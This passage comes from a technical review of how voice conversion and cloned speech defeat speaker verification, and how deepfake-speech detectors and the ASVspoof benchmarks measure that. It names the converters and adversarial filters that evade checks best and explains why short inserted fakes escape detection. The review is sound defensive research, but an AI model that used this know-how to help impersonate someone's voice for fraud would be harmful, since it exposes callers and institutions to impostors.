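The pairwise check passes all four calls because each contains only one voice. The reference check catches the weak converter but not the strong one. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because at 0.57 the check would reject Adler and still accept the impostor.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* notes that a close match can arise because the person spoke or because software reproduced what it had learned from that person's speech. In a case study in *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), an expert examination found support for synthetic recordings being from the same speaker and did not flag them as synthetic, even though it explicitly considered that possibility.

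### What an equal error rate hides

Researchers usually test speaker verification against voice conversion by comparing pairs of two genuine recordings of a person with pairs of one genuine recording and a converted imitation. An equal error rate (EER) above the 50% expected from guessing means that the imitations tend to score higher than the person's own speech.

The EER makes the check look safer than it is, because it is measured at the best threshold for that attack, which a bank cannot know in advance. Suppose similarity scores average 0.6 for genuine pairs and 0.2 for pairs of different people, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the bank sets its threshold at 0.4, it wrongly rejects 2.3% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepts 2.3% of pairs of different people. Suppose a converter then produces recordings that average 0.5 with the same spread. The EER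 against it is 31%, at a threshold of 0.55, but at the bank's threshold the check accepts 84% of the converted recordings.

### Twelve encoders against two converters

Kamel and colleagues also tested the twelve encoders in InterBias-SV against converted speech. The table gives the averages, with 5,000 trials per encoder in each row.

| Test | Mean EER | Standard deviation across encoders |
|---|---|---|
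| Real speech only | 24.1% | 16.6 points |
| Converted with FreeVC | 22.5% | 9.6 points |
| Converted with kNN-VC | 35.7% | 6.0 points |

Speech converted with FreeVC, the converter in SpeakerSleuth's main experiment, appears no harder to reject than unconverted speech from a different person. This fits the earlier suspicion that FreeVC does not reproduce a chosen voice very closely. Speech converted with kNN-VC is much harder to reject. kNN-VC replaces each short slice of the source speech with the most similar slices from recordings of the imitated person, which probably explains why its output resembles that person so well.

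The averages are hard to interpret because they include the five encoders without labelled training. Kamel and colleagues do not give separate conversion results for the other seven, but the standard deviation sets a limit. If the seven have an average EER of $a$ and the five an average of $b$, the standard deviation over all twelve must be at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{7\times5}}{12}\,|a-b|\approx0.49\,|a-b|$$

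For kNN-VC, this means that the two averages differ by at most about 12 points, so the seven speaker-trained encoders must have had an average error rate of at least 30%. On real speech, the spread is much wider, so their average could have been as low as 10%. Conversion may therefore have tripled the error rate of these encoders, which are the ones people would actually use, even though the overall average rose by less than half.

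The small fall in the FreeVC mean might similarly combine a rise for the speaker-trained encoders with a larger fall for the others, which may be more sensitive to traces of processing.

The test may also have included unconverted audio. In the older code that Kamel and colleagues released, a failed conversion returns the original recording. If this happened during the test, some of the supposed imitations were in the source speaker's own voice, and the results understate the danger. An audit of the runs found stored conversion outputs, which makes a wholesale failure unlikely. But the release does not include the list of scored pairs or name the speech collection, and Kamel and colleagues themselves advise against drawing conclusions about vulnerability until someone verifies the conversions.

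Their mean EERs for text-to-speech cloning were even higher, at about 43% for VoiceCraft and 53% for E2 TTS, so clones from E2 TTS tended to match a real recording better than the person's own speech did. In a variant labelled "cross-utterance", the figures were 31% and 37%. The label probably means that clones were compared with a different recording from the one that supplied the voice, which would suggest that a clone is most convincing when compared with its source recording.

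A genuine caller's voice can differ from their earlier recordings as much as an impostor's converted voice does. The change from neutral to fearful speech, described earlier, raised the mean EER by 17 points (from 8.3% to 25.6%). kNN-VC raised it by 12 points, though the two tests used different trials. If Adler calls in a panic, a check may well reject her and accept a calm impostor. Lowering the threshold to accept her also makes it easier for the impostor to pass.

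### Cloned speech in SVeritas

In *SVeritas*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic speech using pairs of recordings in the same speaker's voice. In some pairs both recordings were real, and in others a text-to-speech system (CosyVoice, XTTS or StyleTTS) had generated one of them. The real speech came from the EARS collection of studio recordings. The benchmark's description also mentions voice conversion, but the published spoofing test does not include it.

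The table shows the EERs for clones next to those for telling real people of the same gender apart in the same collection.

| Encoder | Clones | Real women | Real men |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-Base | 25.7% | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| WavLM-Base+ | 23.8% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| ReDimNet | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 5.9% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| MFA-Conformer | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

For ECAPA-TDNN, the clones were only slightly harder to reject than strangers. This is far more encouraging than the text-to-speech results in InterBias-SV, and the choice of generators may explain much of the difference. Recording conditions may also contribute. EARS was recorded in a room without echoes, so its real recordings share acoustics that a clone may lack, and an encoder could reject the clone mostly because of the acoustics rather than the voice.

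The test also seems small. All five EERs for clones are multiples of 1/101, which suggests about a hundred pairs of each kind. MFA-Conformer scored perfectly, but with so few pairs, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

Other results in SVeritas show how much recording conditions can affect a speaker check. ECAPA-TDNN's EER rose from 6% on clean speech to between 16% and 25% when Baali and colleagues added noise and room echo. On recordings of real meetings, it was 20% to 22% with a nearby microphone and 35% to 36% with a distant one. The results for three phone codecs are identical to two decimal places, so they are probably weak evidence about the effect of codecs. A bank that lowers its threshold to accept honest callers in noisy rooms also accepts less accurate imitations.

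### Comparing a recording with many genuine ones

The first defence, *person-of-interest detection*, uses more evidence about the claimed speaker by comparing the suspect recording with a collection of that person's genuine recordings. It needs no examples of fake speech. Its success depends only on how well the generator reproduces that person, whereas a system trained on fakes may fail when a new generator appears.

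Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*, tried two ways to make the comparison. If $x$ is the embedding of the suspect recording and $r_1,\dots,r_M$ are those of the genuine ones, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{centroid}}=\text{sim}\Big(x,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i\Big),\qquad s_{\max}=\max_i\,\text{sim}(x,r_i)$$

The first measures similarity to the person's average voice, and the second measures similarity to the closest single recording. Suppose Adler's collection contains eighteen recordings from her office and two from a train. A genuine call from a train might have a similarity of only 0.35 to the average but 0.70 to one of the train recordings. Using the maximum avoids a false alarm in this case, but it also gives an impostor twenty chances to match, so the threshold has to be higher.

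Pianese and colleagues used the first four seconds of each recording to compare several encoders with three detectors trained on the fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 training set. These are some of the EERs.

| Method | ASVspoof 2019 | FakeAVCeleb | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-LSTM, trained on fakes | 3% | 39% | 33% |
| RawGAT, trained on fakes | 1% | 66% | 53% |
| RawNet2, trained on fakes | 21% | 55% | 51% |
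| ECAPA-TDNN, centroid | 20% | 17% | 30% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, maximum | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| H/ASP, centroid | 17% | 11% | 27% |
| POI-Forensics, centroid | 7% | 22% | 25% |
| POI-Forensics, maximum | 10% | 21% | 15% |

H/ASP is another speaker encoder. POI-Forensics is the audio part of a system that compares both faces and voices with those in genuine videos (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022, *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*).

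The trained detectors do well on material like their training data, but two of them are no better than guessing on the other collections. The person-of-interest methods are more stable. Still, the best result on In-the-Wild, which contains fakes of public figures gathered from the internet, is an EER of 15%. A detector with that error rate might help a newsroom decide which clips to examine, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting a call.

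On In-the-Wild, the centroid method stopped improving at about 20 genuine recordings of the speaker, while the maximum method kept improving as Pianese and colleagues added more. They suggest that because internet recordings vary widely, a larger reference set is more likely to contain a good match. Some of that benefit may come from matching the microphone or room. For two of the collections, the reference set held all the person's other genuine recordings, and some of these could come from the same session as the one under test.

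The effect of adding noise to the training speech also suggests that the encoders respond to more than the voice. Pianese and colleagues trained a second version of POI-Forensics this way. It performed better on noisy recordings, but on the original ones its EER with the maximum method rose from 10% to 18% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 15% to 19% on In-the-Wild. The training may have made the encoder less sensitive to traces of synthesis as well as to background sound.

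The results on FakeAVCeleb may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Its videos come from VoxCeleb2, which was also used to train all the encoders in the comparison, so some of the speakers may have appeared in the training data. More importantly for impersonation by conversion, FakeAVCeleb's fake voices came from a text-to-speech system, and the ASVspoof figures combine text-to-speech with conversion. Pianese and colleagues do not report results for converted speech alone.

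One embedding for a whole recording can average away a fault in a single sound. Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, therefore compare individual speech sounds. One network labels each short slice of audio with a phoneme, such as "s" or "ee", and another computes 768 numbers for the slice. The system averages neighbouring slices of the same sound and stores the results in a dictionary for the person. When it receives a suspect recording, it compares each "s" only with the person's genuine examples of "s" and keeps the smallest distance:

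$$d_i=\min_{f\in F_a}\big(1-\text{sim}(f_i,f)\big),\qquad D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i$$

Here $f_i$ describes the $i$-th sound, $F_a$ holds the person's examples of the same phoneme, and $N$ is the number of sounds in the recording. A large $D$ suggests a fake, and the separate distances show which sounds contributed most. Salvi and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the whole-recording method and better robustness to processing.

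The dictionary needs 100 genuine recordings of each person, so that it includes examples of even rare sounds. A head of government has thousands, and a finance director might have enough recorded meetings, but most people would have to make the recordings specially. Public figures are the easiest to protect this way, but they are also the easiest to imitate, because anyone can get recordings of their speech.

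*The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes a further step of asking whether a recording is more typical of the person's real speech or of clones of that person. Studies it reviews found that the differences between real and cloned speech vary with the speaker, the speech sound and the generator. A comparison made with one converter's imitations of Adler may therefore not apply to another converter's.

### Recovering the voice behind the conversion

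The second defence tries to recover the source speaker's voice, which software might be trained to do because converters leak some of it. The recovered voice should be Adler's if she made the call, but if an impostor used a converter, it should be the impostor's and would again not match hers.

*Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) proposed identifying the source speaker partly to help find suspects in financial fraud. *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024* (2024) provided speech converted by 16 methods and added the task of recognising which method produced a recording. A system called Revelio used the imitated person's voice to help separate out the source speaker.

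*Expose Your Disguise* combines these ideas in a system called TRIDENT. Its main part resembles ECAPA-TDNN, but the training labels name the source speaker instead of the person whose voice listeners hear. One additional branch learns to recognise the conversion method, because different methods hide the source in different ways. It passes its internal values to the main part. Another branch learns to recognise the imitated speaker, and an extra training term pushes the two voices apart:

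$$L=L_{\text{source}}+0.1\,\big(\overline{\text{sim}}_{\text{converted}}-\overline{\text{sim}}_{\text{genuine}}\big)$$

Each $\overline{\text{sim}}$ is the average similarity between the recovered source voice and the imitated voice. Training lowers that similarity for converted speech and raises it for genuine speech, where both branches should identify the same person. During use, the system receives only the recording, without a label for whether it was converted.

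The researchers trained TRIDENT on 9,583 speakers and seven converters, then tested it on 40 other speakers, with three reference recordings for each. The table gives the share of converted recordings for which the true source speaker ranked first among the 40. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Converter | ECAPA-TDNN | TRIDENT | TRIDENT, after a mobile phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIN-VC | 10.9% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
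| VQVC | 4.8% | 83.4% | 63.7% |
| VQVC+ | 11.2% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| BNE-Seq2seqMoL | 1.7% | 77.4% | 60.8% |
| FreeVC | 6.3% | 93.7% | 85.1% |
| Diff-HierVC | 9.5% | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| DDDM-VC | 6.5% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Average | 7.3% | 91.0% | 79.1% |

Revelio averaged 78.9% on the original files. TRIDENT also identified the speaker of 98.5% of genuine recordings, so it rarely invented a hidden source.

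For the phone test, the researchers played the recordings through a loudspeaker into one phone and captured them on another over a real mobile call. They report 86% performance under real-world conditions, but that figure averages the mobile call with two tests over an internet voice service. The mobile call alone gave 79%, with an EER of about 10%, compared with 4.2% on the original files.

The hardest converter in the table, BNE-Seq2seqMoL, generates new timing instead of copying it from the source. This may remove one clue to the original speaker, though its recogniser-based content encoder could matter just as much. A converter that reduces speech to text before generating it again leaves almost no acoustic trace of the original speaker, which is why the researchers exclude text-to-speech from their method.

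TRIDENT also does worse on converters that were not in its training data. When the researchers left out DDDM-VC and other methods, its success on DDDM-VC fell from 95% to 76%. Across four unfamiliar converters, TRIDENT averaged 71.5% and Revelio 64.8%. This lead is smaller than on familiar converters, so some of TRIDENT's advantage seems to come from having been trained on the converter.

Success also depends on the number of possible sources. For the four converters tested at every scale, the true speaker ranked first 95% of the time among 40 people, 82% among 100 and 70% among 231. The last test drew on several speech collections, so the number of people was not the only difference. Its EER was 4.6%, which means that a search through 10,000 unrelated voices at the equal-error threshold would return about 460 false matches. The method is therefore more useful when phone records or bank transfers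 have already narrowed the suspects to a few people.

TRIDENT works better with more speech, both in the suspects' reference recordings and in the clip being tested. It ranked the right person first 80% of the time with one reference recording per suspect and 96% of the time with twenty. One-second clips were mostly useless, and results became reasonable at about five seconds. The system was trained only on English and coped well with several other languages, but its accuracy dropped markedly for Chinese. Heavy noise also reduced accuracy, but it made the speech sound so unnatural that a caller using it might arouse suspicion.

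These tests measure how well TRIDENT identifies the impostor, but Adler's company needs to know whether the speaker is Adler. The clerk has recordings of Adler but probably none of the impostor, so the clerk can't rank suspects and can only check whether the recovered voice matches Adler's closely enough. The EER is of limited help with this check. If the researchers compared each converted recording with all 40 speakers, the imitated person is only one of 39 wrong answers, so frequent false matches with that person would hardly change the overall error rate. A more relevant test would report how often the recovered voice passes as the imitated speaker's at a fixed threshold.

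### Joining verification with a synthetic-speech detector

Speaker verification can accept a converted voice, and a synthetic-speech detector can accept an impostor who speaks naturally. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), which describes a database for testing defences, lists voice conversion among the known threats to speaker verification. King concludes that verification systems must include a countermeasure, a detector that works alongside the identity check.

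The simplest combined system accepts a caller only if both components do. The next table uses invented error rates for the two components and assumes that their errors are independent.

| Outcome | Verification alone | Detector alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the honest caller | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Accepts an impostor's natural voice | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| Accepts an impostor's converted voice | 60% | 10% | 6% |

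The combination cuts the success of converted calls from 60% to 6%, but it rejects more than three times as many honest callers as verification alone. The independence assumption may also not hold. A better converter could get past both components at once, and a poor phone line could make both reject the same honest person.

A system can also combine the scores before it decides, but if it adds them, a high score for one question can hide a low score for the other. Suppose $v$ is the calibrated log-likelihood ratio for "same speaker" against "different speaker", and $d$ is the one for "natural" against "converted". An impostor who speaks in their own voice might have $v=-6$ and $d=6$, while Adler on a poor line might have $v=1$ and $d=-1$, so both would get a sum of 0.

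A better rule treats the two kinds of impostor as separate explanations. Let $\pi_G$, $\pi_N$ and $\pi_C$ be the prior probabilities of a genuine caller, a natural-voiced impostor and a converted one. If conversion is good enough to give the same verification scores as the real person, and the two scores are otherwise independent, the odds that the caller is genuine are

$$\frac{\pi_G}{\pi_N e^{-v}+\pi_C e^{-d}}$$

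If either score is low, the denominator is large, and a high value of the other score cannot offset this. With priors of 98%, 1% and 1%, the formula gives the impostor in the example a 20% probability of being genuine and Adler a 97% probability. Setting the priors and calibrating both scores requires data that resemble the bank's own calls, including calls with converted voices.

The gain depends on how well the detector works on the impostor's converter. Pianese and colleagues also scored detectors working in tandem with speaker verification, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means that the detector adds nothing. The LCNN-LSTM detector scored 0.08 on ASVspoof 2019, 0.84 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.99 on In-the-Wild, so it added almost nothing on recordings from the internet. The last two figures are approximate because the error weights came from ASVspoof 2019.

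Even with a perfect detector, a system that requires natural speech would reject Adler every time she called with a synthetic copy of her own voice, and the company would need another way to confirm who she is.

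## Benchmark tests of synthetic-speech detectors

A synthetic-speech detector protects Adler's company only if it works on the converter the impostor uses, and its developers probably had no examples from that converter. King calls this a fundamental problem for the field, along with the fact that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. Benchmarks measure both problems by testing detectors on fakes from systems missing from the training data.

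### How a detector learns

Like a speaker encoder, a detector has a front end that extracts features from the sound and a later part that condenses them. It is trained on recordings labeled as genuine or fake instead of by speaker, and it outputs a single score.

Older front ends compute spectral features, such as the energy in each frequency band over time. Other front ends work directly on the waveform. RawNet2 passes four seconds of audio through 20 fixed filters and then six blocks of trained layers. AASIST starts with a similar encoder and adds a network that relates patterns over time to patterns across frequencies. Most of the best recent detectors instead start from WavLM or wav2vec 2.0, which both learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech. Developers add a small classifier and train it together with the speech model on labelled fakes.

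If $p_y$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label $y$, training typically minimises

$$L=-w_y\log p_y$$

The weight $w_y$ compensates for unequal numbers of genuine and fake recordings. The training set of ASVspoof 5, the latest of the shared tests described below, has 163,560 fakes and 18,797 genuine recordings, so a detector could get 90% of it right by labeling every recording fake. Weizman and colleagues therefore gave each genuine recording three times the weight of a fake.

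Developers add noise, echo and compression to the training recordings so that the detector does not depend on clean sound. Many then average the scores of several detectors.

### What a converter leaves behind

A vocoder has to fill in fine detail missing from the mel spectrogram, and it can introduce small errors, particularly at high frequencies. Text-to-speech and voice conversion often use the same vocoders, so a detector trained on one kind of fake can catch some of the other. According to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025), all three voice converters in that benchmark's final test use a vocoder called HiFi-GAN, as do at least two of the text-to-speech systems.

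A newer vocoder can remove the trace that a detector relies on. BigVGAN, for example, extends HiFi-GAN with a step that reduces high-frequency errors. Two text-to-speech systems from the ASVspoof 5 development set reappear in the final test with BigVGAN as their vocoder. The equal error rate (EER) of the detector AASIST on these systems rises from about 7% to about 17%. The final test also includes compressed audio, so the new vocoder probably accounts for only part of the rise.

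Other traces depend on how the system produces speech. A detector that has learned to spot the unnatural timing of text-to-speech software would be of little use against most voice converters, because they keep a real person's timing. Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of recordings and found that those from one converter overlapped with those of genuine speech, while those from two text-to-speech systems clearly differed.

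Missing room noise is another possible clue, but an impostor can restore it. One ASVspoof 5 converter extracts the background noise from the source recording and adds it to the output. The converted recordings in DEEP-VOICE, the collection used in *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026), also have their original background, which was separated from the voice before conversion and added back afterward.

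A detector can score well on a benchmark by using clues unrelated to synthesis. For example, if one system saves every file with the same peak volume, a detector can get an excellent score by measuring volume, then fail when someone changes that setting. Researchers found such shortcuts in earlier ASVspoof collections, including differences in the silence before and after the speech. For the development and final test sets of ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues equalised the peak volume, trimmed random amounts of silence and cut the speech to random lengths of 4 to 10 seconds. They left the training set unchanged to encourage developers to find methods that do not learn the shortcuts.

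### The ASVspoof series

ASVspoof has been the main shared test of synthetic-speech detectors since its first challenge in 2015. The organisers supply labelled training data, and research teams submit scores for recordings whose labels they do not have. The table summarises the recent editions.

| Edition | Genuine speech | Fakes in the final test | Transmission and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
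| 2019 | Studio recordings of about 100 people | 13 systems, 11 of them absent from training | None |
| 2021, telephone part | Same source | The same 13 systems | Seven conditions, including phone lines |
| 2021, media part | Same source, plus speakers from conversion contests | A wider range of systems | Media formats such as MP3 |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Audiobooks recorded at home by almost 2,000 people | 16 attacks, all absent from training | Eleven conditions, including phone lines and neural compression |

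In 2021, teams had to train on the clean recordings from 2019. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* (2026) reports that the telephone test had 181,566 recordings, split evenly across seven conditions.

ASVspoof 5 is a particularly useful test of unfamiliar voice conversion because its training fakes all come from text-to-speech systems. The development set has five text-to-speech systems and three voice converters, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The final test has six text-to-speech systems, three voice converters and seven attacks that pass a fake through an *adversarial filter*, a filter tuned to fool a particular kind of software.

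### Conversion and text-to-speech compared

Wang and colleagues tested two detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, as well as a version of ECAPA-TDNN for speaker verification. The table lists equal error rates (EERs) on the final test, excluding the filtered attacks. The averages are simple means of the published figures.

| Fakes | Speaker verification | RawNet2 | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter using phonetic posteriorgrams | 21.1% | 23.6% | 13.4% |
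| Converter using diffusion | 10.0% | 29.8% | 21.0% |
| Converter that restores background noise | 15.8% | 42.0% | 31.4% |
| Average of the three converters | 15.6% | 31.8% | 21.9% |
| Average of five neural text-to-speech systems | 34.6% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Text-to-speech from joined pieces of real speech | 49.8% | 63.8% | 60.0% |

On average, the three voice converters are somewhat harder to detect than neural text-to-speech but much worse at passing as the claimed speaker. The converter that restores background noise is the hardest to detect, perhaps because the noise hides some of its errors. Three converters are too few to support broad conclusions about voice conversion.

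The gap is wider on the development set, which has no compression. AASIST's EER averaged 15.6% on the three converters and 5.1% on four neural text-to-speech systems, while RawNet2's averaged 32.5% and 17.6%. The detectors may have done worse on conversion because all the fakes in their training data were text-to-speech. Training them on both kinds would test this. Weizman and colleagues' adapted language model, described earlier, was also trained without converted speech and also did worse on it.

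The system in the last row of the table uses an old method that joins short pieces of the person's real recordings, so most of the sound is genuine and there are no vocoder traces. Both detectors tended to rate these fakes as more genuine than real speech.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 53 competing teams. Teams could enter a closed contest, limited to the official training data, or an open one that allowed models such as WavLM. Error rates for text-to-speech, conversion and filtered attacks were substantially lower in the open contest than in the closed one, and varied much less between the three groups. Fakes made from joined pieces of real speech were the hardest to detect in the closed contest but among the easiest in the open one. The hardest to detect in the open contest were fakes made with YourTTS, a freely available voice-cloning system.

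The filters had more selective effects. One type, Malacopula, moves a fake's speaker embedding closer to the claimed speaker's. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the noise-restoring converter, the verification EER rose from 15.8% to 34.7%, while AASIST's fell from 31.4% to 27.6%. The effect on the diffusion converter was similar. An impostor can therefore improve the match to Adler's voice without making the fake harder to detect.

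The other type, Malafide, targets the detector. Its designers tuned it against AASIST, and on one text-to-speech system it raised AASIST's EER from 16.4% to 50.0%. It also raised RawNet2's EER from 22.6% to 57.6%, so an impostor may not need access to the detector a bank uses.

### Error rates in 2026

The baseline AASIST had an overall EER of 29.1% on the final test in 2024, and the best open entry reached 2.59% by combining several models. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) describes a system with an EER of 3.60%, ranging from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on YourTTS. An overall EER is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for a particular generator.

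Commercial detectors now do even better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper about its own detector, cites EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for four rival products on a public leaderboard, Speech DF Arena. The leaderboard has no documentation of which part of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data it uses, so its results are only roughly comparable with the challenge results. The company's detector catches at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including both types of adversarial filter.

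These scores depend partly on when the detectors were developed. Wang and colleagues have released the database, so developers can now see which changes improve results on those 16 attacks, which the teams in 2024 could not do. The newest results show that a detector can handle nearly all of the ASVspoof 5 attacks, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would detect speech from a new converter.

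### Phone lines and neural compression

Compression can remove the traces a detector relies on or add similar ones to genuine speech. The 3.60% system has an EER between 2.9% and 3.5% in ten of the eleven compression conditions, and 4.5% in the other, which simulates calls from real devices to a call centre. This increase is modest and smaller than the differences in EER between attacks.

Genuine speech may be harder to classify correctly than fake speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) attributes its models' poor results on ASVspoof 5 to compressed genuine recordings, since one model was nearly perfect on every attack. Training on the benchmark's own data halved the equal error rate. Adding noise, room echo and resampling to the training recordings brought the rate below 5.56%, the best single-system result in the challenge. Adding neural compression made little difference.

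Neural compression is a more basic problem for detectors. A *neural codec* uses one network to reduce speech to a short code and another to rebuild the waveform, much as a vocoder does. Encodec, a neural codec, was the hardest condition in the open contest. Wang and colleagues conclude that vocoder-like traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, because genuine recordings can contain them too.

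*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) reports that one detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.1% on that benchmark but 33.1% on fakes from speech generators that use neural codecs. When the researchers also passed the genuine recordings through codecs, the EER rose to 45.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training on codec speech reduced the EER from 33.1% to 10.7% in the first codec test and from 45.3% to 22.1% in the second, but raised it to 51.6% on ASVspoof 5. If phone companies adopt neural codecs, a detector that has learned to flag codec traces will also flag genuine callers.

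### Losses on unfamiliar collections

The next table compares each detector's EER on the benchmark it was developed for with its EER on other data.

| Detector | Front end | Own benchmark | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | Waveform | 4.1% (2019) | 12.4% (2021 telephone) |
| AASIST | Waveform | 0.8% (2019) | 17.4% (2021 telephone) |
| Weizman and colleagues' adapted model | Pre-trained speech recogniser | 0.4% (2019) | 6.5% (2021 telephone) |
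| Four top open entries | Pre-trained speech models | 3.3% to 4.3% (ASVspoof 5) | 16.3% to 26.6% (2019) |
| The same four entries | Pre-trained speech models | 3.3% to 4.3% (ASVspoof 5) | 13.1% to 25.6% (2021 telephone) |

The first two rows come from *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026). AASIST did far better than RawNet2 on the 2019 test but worse on the 2021 telephone test, so a ranking on familiar data can reverse on unfamiliar data. The adapted model did better than both, but the compressed speech in its training may have helped as much as its pre-trained front end.

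The four top entries did worse on fakes from 2019 than on the more modern ones in ASVspoof 5, so old fakes are not necessarily easy for a new detector. But the genuine speech also differed, with home recordings of audiobooks in ASVspoof 5 and studio recordings in the 2019 data, and the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in performance came from the fakes.

More varied training data helps, up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained a detector with a wav2vec front end on seven combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, then tested each version on 14 collections. With all the test recordings pooled, the EER ranged from 26.0% for the worst combination to 12.7% for the best. The best version's EER on individual collections ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%. Adding the 2019 data to that version's training set raised the pooled EER slightly.

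### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Even the EERs in that table assume that someone has found the best threshold for each collection. To rank the entries to ASVspoof 5, the organisers used a cost that treats flagging a genuine recording as nearly twice as bad as passing a fake:

$$\text{cost}=1.90\times\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}$$

The detection cost was calculated once with the best possible threshold and once with a threshold fixed in advance. A detector that passes every recording has a cost of 1. The better half of the open entries had a typical cost of 0.33 on YourTTS at the best threshold, which could mean 10% false alarms and 14% misses.

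The winning entry in the open condition had the lowest detection cost when each entry was scored at its best threshold, but its cost was near 1 at the fixed threshold. The rules set the fixed threshold at $-\log 1.90$, or about $-0.64$, assuming that scores were log-likelihood ratios, with higher values for genuine speech. The winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, all above $-0.64$, so every fake passed as genuine.

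Wang and colleagues fixed most of the problem by converting each score $y$ to $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$. Another leading entry had already calibrated its scores and did well on both measures. A company buying a detector needs to know how it performs at a fixed threshold, preferably on the company's own phone calls.

### Does the speaker affect the score?

An average error rate may also be wrong for a particular person. Dar and Ross suspect that detectors learn to associate certain voices with genuine speech and others with fakes. The 2019 training set has only 20 speakers, so a detector could plausibly learn traits of those people instead of signs of synthesis. But because the fakes imitate speakers in the same collection, their argument also requires that the imitations differ from the real voices in some regular way, or that some people have a larger share of fakes than others.

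Dar and Ross devised an *identity sensitivity score* to find recordings where the speaker might matter. It starts with the detector's estimated probability that a recording is fake, written as log-odds $\ell$. ECAPA-TDNN then measures the recording's similarity $c_i$ to each of ten other speakers, and the method computes

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell+5c_i)}}$$

The sensitivity score is the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of the ten values of $p_i$. For AASIST on the 2019 test, the median score was 29 times as high for recordings the detector got wrong as for those it got right, and for RawNet2 it was 52 times as high.

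This calculation changes neither the recording nor the detector, so it cannot directly show that the detector uses the speaker's identity. The sensitivity score mostly measures how close the detector's original probability is to 0.5. For example, if the quartiles of $c_i$ are 0.05 and 0.25, the score is about 0.21 when that probability is 0.50, but about 0.02 when it is 0.01. Borderline decisions are more often wrong, whatever made them borderline. In predicting AASIST's errors on the 2019 test, the sensitivity score had an area under the curve of 0.954, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Distance from 0.5 alone gave 0.936, so the speaker comparison adds only a little information.

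Dar and Ross then tested the detectors with actual changes of speaker. For each detector, they took 500 genuine recordings it had classified correctly, half with the highest sensitivity scores and half with the lowest. They used FreeVC to convert each recording to a randomly chosen voice and measured how much the detector's probability changed.

| Detector | Mean change, high sensitivity | Mean change, low sensitivity |
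|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.107 | 0.0056 |
| RawNet2 | 0.040 | 0.0013 |

AASIST's output moved 19 times as far for the high-sensitivity recordings, and RawNet2's moved about 31 times as far. Dar and Ross take this as evidence that the score measures sensitivity to identity. But FreeVC also turned every genuine recording into a machine-made one, and a detector should respond to that. Outputs near 0.5 will also move further for any given change in log-odds. Like Lee and colleagues, Dar and Ross did not convert each recording to its own speaker's voice as a control.

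The small changes matter more for someone worried about fraud. After conversion, a detector should give a probability of a fake close to 1. The low-sensitivity recordings started near 0, and each would have had to rise by almost 0.5 to reach Dar and Ross's cut-off. AASIST's mean change was 0.0056, so at most three of its 250 recordings can have reached the cut-off, and none of RawNet2's can have. The two detectors therefore classified nearly all of these converted recordings as genuine, although a lower cut-off might have caught more. Both were trained on the 2019 fakes, which predate FreeVC.

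It is unclear how far this applies to current detectors, because ASVspoof 5 has 400 training speakers instead of 20, and Dar and Ross did not test detectors with pre-trained front ends.

It makes sense for Adler's company to test the detector on her own speech. If she has a hoarse voice or a poor microphone, her genuine calls may regularly score 0.4, and a score of 0.45 on a suspicious call would then mean little. Twenty genuine recordings over the usual phone line would give a rough idea of her normal range. Even if the detector flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate for her calls could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To estimate how often the detector misses converted speech, the company would also need to convert other people's speech to Adler's voice with several converters and test the results.

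### A short fake in a genuine recording

ASVspoof fakes are synthetic from beginning to end, but a single converted turn leaves most of a call genuine. A *partly fake recording* can be harder to detect because most detectors combine evidence over the whole file. If a fraction $f$ of the recording is fake, a simple average of the scores for short slices is

$$\bar s=(1-f)\,s_{\text{genuine}}+f\,s_{\text{fake}}$$

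If genuine slices score 0.1 and fake ones 0.9, a four-second converted turn in a 20-second recording gives an average of 0.26. A converted word lasting 0.4 seconds gives 0.12, close to the 0.1 of a wholly genuine recording. Yet a changed word can matter a great deal. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of inserting "not" to reverse a sentence's meaning.

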